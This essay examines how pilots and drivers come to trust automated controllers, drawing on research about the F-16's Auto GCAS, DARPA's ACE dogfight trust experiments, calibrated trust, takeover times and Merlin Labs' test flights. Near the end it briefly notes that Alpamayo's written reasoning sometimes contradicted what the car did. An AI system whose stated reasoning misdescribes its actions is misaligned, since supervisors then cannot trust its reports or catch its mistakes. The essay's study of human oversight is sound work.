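Supervised cars and the Air Force's AI-flown F-16s both depend on a person to catch the controller's mistakes. That person's trust in the controller partly determines how closely they watch it. Researchers have measured this trust with interviews, eye trackers and counts of takeovers. Some of the best field evidence comes from F-16 pilots who fly with Auto GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up just before it would hit the ground. Auto GCAS is conventional software, but like a learned controller, it moves the control surfaces before a pilot could review its decision.

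### F-16 pilots and automatic pull-ups

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it can protect them only if they accept it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and then interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The researchers searched transcripts of the 20- to 60-minute interviews for common reasons to trust or distrust the system.

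False alarms mattered most. The designers had ranked "do no harm" first, "do not impede" second and "avoid collision" last, which makes sense for a collision-avoidance system that pilots can switch off.

To find out how late an automatic pull-up must come to avoid being a nuisance, the developers asked pilots to fly toward terrain and recover by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that limit and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots typically recover 1.5 seconds before the last moment, an automatic pull-up 2 seconds before it is a nuisance, but one 1 second before it is not. Once the developers had dealt with false alarms, the test pilots became much more accepting.

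The test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work reliably in tests, and because its roll to wings level and 5 g pull matched their training. Two chevrons on the head-up display move together as a pull-up approaches, so pilots could anticipate it.

Unlike test pilots, many squadron pilots may never see Auto GCAS activate. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the Air Force introduced the system in 2014. A single survey can relate pilots' opinions to their use of the system, but it can't show how either changes over time.

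*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) followed F-16 pilots over time and reports the first year of interviews. Saves by Auto-GCAS increased trust. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first credited save, of an F-16 in Syria. Pilots remained somewhat sceptical and tended to attribute faults to hardware. To the researchers' surprise, they also reported that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation. Such harm would have given pilots another reason to switch the system off.

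Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They base this on interviews, which don't compare each pilot's expectations with a measured failure rate. A broken sensor may be no reason to doubt the software, but a pilot in a dive needs both to work, so the habit of blaming hardware is only partly reassuring.

### The trust experiments in the L-29

DARPA's ACE programme, which produced the AI dogfights, tried to measure trust during flight. According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*, the aims were to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a pilot who trusts an agent too much needs to trust it less.

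Test pilots sat in the back of an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer at the University of Iowa, and managed a wider battle while sensors recorded their physiological responses. A person in the front seat flew the aircraft, which appeared to dogfight by itself. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes a safety pilot who carried out AI-generated control inputs. Johns Hopkins APL, the programme's technical adviser on trust, describes another pilot "acting as the AI". These accounts may refer to different phases of the work or to the same set-up.

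Staging the flights this way was much safer than giving an untested agent the controls, but it also changed what the pilots had to trust. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* quotes Lt. Col. Patrick Highland saying an ACE pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". In the L-29, however, a colleague still held the stick. A person relaying commands also can't reproduce an agent's fastest corrections.

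Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, took nine pilots through nine short combat scenarios in live flight. They used three main signs of trust, and each has another possible explanation:

| Sign of more trust | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| fewer takeovers | the agent did nothing alarming |
| fewer glances to check on the agent | the other task needed more attention |
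| lower mental workload | the fight was in an easy phase |

In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to relate pilots' workload to the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks. Highland and colleagues checked their measures against pilots' own ratings of trust. They left it to later work to determine whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

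ACE also recorded the average time between takeovers, a measure modelled on the miles between takeovers in self-driving cars. This number depends on both the agent's behaviour and the pilot's judgement. Suppose two pilots each watch 20 manoeuvres, ten of which are unsafe. One pilot takes over in nine of the unsafe manoeuvres and one of the safe ones, while the other takes over in five of each. Both have ten takeovers, but the first is a much better supervisor. To tell them apart, an experiment has to include failures that the researchers know about.

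Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. The flights were real, but the agents' control was again simulated. With the system on, pilots performed their tasks better, had a lower workload and trusted the agent more. The extra trust is a benefit only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little.

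ACE's published work therefore covers how to detect pilots' trust more than whether that trust was justified. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, an article about the company that led the first phase of the research, describes comparing trust with the agent's real ability as the next step. DARPA held a trust event with simulators in January 2023 and planned trust-calibration flights on the X-62A for later that year. No results from either appear to be public.

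### Calibrated trust and the two errors

Much of this research builds on a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. People base it on what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too little don't use it when it would help them (disuse), and people who trust it too much over-rely on it (misuse).

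Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a test for both errors by Okamura and Yamada. It uses the probability that a person would succeed at a task (P_man), the probability that the machine would (P_auto), and the person's own estimate of the machine's probability (P_trust):

- over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

A driver over-trusts an automatic system if she believes it avoids 99.9 percent of hazards when it actually avoids 95 percent. If she avoids 99 percent on her own, she would be safer driving herself.

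The test fits a choice between person and machine, but a supervisor works together with the machine. A driver can therefore be right to use a system and still rely on it too much. Suppose the system avoids 99.9 percent of hazards and the driver alone avoids 99 percent. Under the test, she can't over-trust the system, because it is better than she is. But if she catches half of its failures while she pays attention, one hazard in 2,000 causes a crash. If her confidence leads her to stop watching, the rate rises to one in 1,000.

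The military has encountered both too little trust in automation and too much. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Gen. Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were satisfied that the aircraft were safe. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* describes friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air-defence system, which people were supposed to control but trusted so much that it became, in effect, a fully autonomous weapon.

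Distrust of one drone may spread to others less easily than designers fear. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports an experiment in which experience with one unreliable drone did not reduce fighter pilots' trust in similar ones. Lyons, who worked on the study, said it needs to be replicated.

### Drivers who watch the road and still crash

Over-reliance is easier to study in cars, because many ordinary drivers supervise partial automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people. Those whose car could keep itself in its lane were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only about ten people drove that car, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

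A common remedy is to have the car check that the driver's eyes are on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this is enough. On a test track, drivers supervised a highly reliable system that eventually failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) were looking at the object but hit it anyway, because they expected the car to deal with it.

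This result weakens the case for driver-monitoring cameras, which can detect where a driver is looking but not what the driver expects. The cameras still help when drivers look away.

Automation does not always make people less observant. Kennedy (2021) compared how often people flying with manual control, partial automation and full automation overlooked an unexpected intruder on the runway. They overlooked it least often with partial automation, which gave them a moderate workload. The rates for full automation and manual control did not differ significantly. The amount of work left to the person may therefore matter as much as the amount of automation.

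### Whether a person can rescue a failing controller

A person can react to an expected signal in a quarter of a second, but taking over from automation takes longer because the person must also understand the situation, choose a response and reach the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device and responded faster in urgent situations. Many of these studies gave drivers a warning, but a learned controller that makes a mistake may give none.

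Whether 2.7 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly the failure develops. Suppose a car has 0.9 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and a steering fault accelerates it sideways at a m/s². It crosses the line after

t = √(1.8 / a) seconds

At a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², the car takes 3 seconds to leave its lane, so a typical driver could just correct the drift in time. At 3 m/s², it takes about 0.8 seconds, much less than an average takeover. A driver already gripping the wheel will take over faster than average, but has very little time to tell a fault from a deliberate swerve.

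The same is true of an aircraft just after takeoff. If a fault pushes it downward at a m/s² and the pilot responds after t seconds with an equally strong pull, it loses

½at² + (at)² / (2a) = at² metres

before it stops descending. At 5 m/s², a half-second response costs 1.25 metres and a two-second response costs 20. An aircraft 15 metres above the runway would survive the first and hit the ground in the second.

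*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests by Ribbit, a Canadian company whose autopilot flies a two-seat light aircraft from gate to gate. The safety pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch during takeoff and landing, but moved it away in cruise, when the aircraft had height to spare.

A safety pilot or driver therefore can't be the main protection against a controller that fails within a second. Engineers have to give the person more time to react, by limiting how hard the controller can steer or by testing at a safe height, or let an automatic system respond, as the X-62A's safety trips do. The person is much more useful for catching failures that build up over several seconds and for refusing to engage the controller in conditions it can't handle.

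### Familiar behaviour and explanations

People often trust a machine more when it behaves as they would. The Auto GCAS test pilots liked its pull-up partly because it was the one they had learned. Familiar behaviour can also help a supervisor notice sooner when the machine departs from it.

Pilots' trust in an autopilot is a poor guide to its safety. On the Ribbit aircraft, any sudden nose-down movement just after takeoff made pilots distrust the autopilot, even if the movement was safe and stable. In another test, the aircraft had to pitch and roll at increasing rates so that engineers could measure its response. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the autopilot was, although they knew the autopilot had finer control. During taxiing, the autopilot accelerated and braked gently, as its engineers intended, but impatient pilots sometimes took over.

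These observations come from two pilots and three engineers who carried out the tests themselves. They rated their trust afterwards using cockpit video and flight data, so hindsight may have affected the ratings. Ribbit has also not published enough about its software to show whether the controller was learned. The pattern is still believable, because the pilots admitted to reactions that went against what they knew.

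Explanations raise a similar problem because they can increase warranted trust and risk-taking at the same time. Auto GCAS's chevrons accurately show how close an automatic pull-up is, and test pilots said this helped them anticipate the system. Lyons and colleagues raised the possibility that pilots could also use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before. Ho and colleagues later found that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations.

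Taylor's company, SoarTech, designed a helmet display for pilots supervising a dogfight agent. It showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive or defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and how hard it was about to turn. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate. The display also had to present the information more slowly than the agent produced it, because an agent can reassess a fight several times a second.

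Such a display builds warranted trust only if it changes when the agent is likely to fail. Researchers can test this by checking whether the agent wins about three-quarters of the time when the display shows a 75 percent chance of winning. Okamura and Yamada found that each of four cue designs improved people's calibration, and Taylor points out that a good display must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the agent. A written explanation can sound sensible without meeting this standard. Alpamayo's written reasoning, for instance, sometimes contradicted what the car did.

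### Merlin's test flights and the pilots' union

Merlin Labs, an American startup, is trying to win trust by flying its system with a pilot on board. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 demonstration in a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to its new course. The system later landed the aircraft in a slight crosswind. The pilot approved each decision like the course change, but he could not have approved every control movement during the landing.

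The Air Line Pilots Association, a union for over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots, accepts automation that supports pilots but opposes replacing them. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that technology "will never be a substitute for the pilots on an aircraft", and that the most important safety feature will always be two well-trained and rested pilots. The union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but its argument has some force, because current certification methods can't establish that a learned controller works without a pilot as backup. Ambrosi's claim that this will always be true is harder to defend, because it dismisses any future evidence to the contrary.

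Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, replied that "we're not flipping a switch to uncrewed airplanes" and that the company wants to put AI alongside pilots and build trust. He also argues that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents. That figure is a better argument for adding automation to a crew than for replacing the crew, because accident statistics leave out the flights on which a pilot prevented an accident and so don't show that removing pilots would make flying safer.

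Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the engineers behind the ACAS Xu networks, told CNN that AI could improve safety but that the industry has "a long way to go" in hardening the technology and establishing trust.

In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), an Air Force colonel who had managed ACE, argues for gradual exposure. He points out that carmakers introduced one assistance feature at a time and kept a person supervising, which let them test each feature while drivers got used to it. The Air Force was trying to jump to full autonomy with one test aircraft. He proposed starting with narrow aids such as Auto GCAS and Death Claw, which steers the last part of a gun attack, and then turning whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft. The VENOM F-16s are a small step in that direction.

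Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The 3/n rule gives the same figure for a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Gradual exposure is the only realistic way to collect that much experience, but drivers' attention can fade as they get used to a system. Developers therefore need to measure how well people supervise the system at each stage, as well as how well the controller performs.

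### Saves, failures and demonstrations

A faultless demonstration can change how a passenger feels about a controller while adding almost no evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a controller fails on average either once in 100 hours or once in 10,000. The worse controller would complete a one-hour flight without failing 99 percent of the time and the better one 99.99 percent, so one successful flight raises the odds that the controller is the better one by only 1 percent. The worse controller would complete 300 hours without failing about 5 percent of the time and the better one about 97 percent, so 300 faultless hours raise those odds nearly twentyfold.

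One save by Auto GCAS is stronger evidence than one such flight because it tests the system in the situation it was built for. If the system works in either 50 or 98 percent of dives, a single save almost doubles the odds that the higher figure is correct. This holds only if people hear about failures as reliably as saves. A crashed F-16 is hard to hide, but a takeover on a test flight becomes public only if the developer reports it.

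CNN reports that Merlin has completed hundreds of test flights but does not say how many times a pilot took over. Those flights could justify a good deal of trust if the company published every takeover, its cause and the software version in use.
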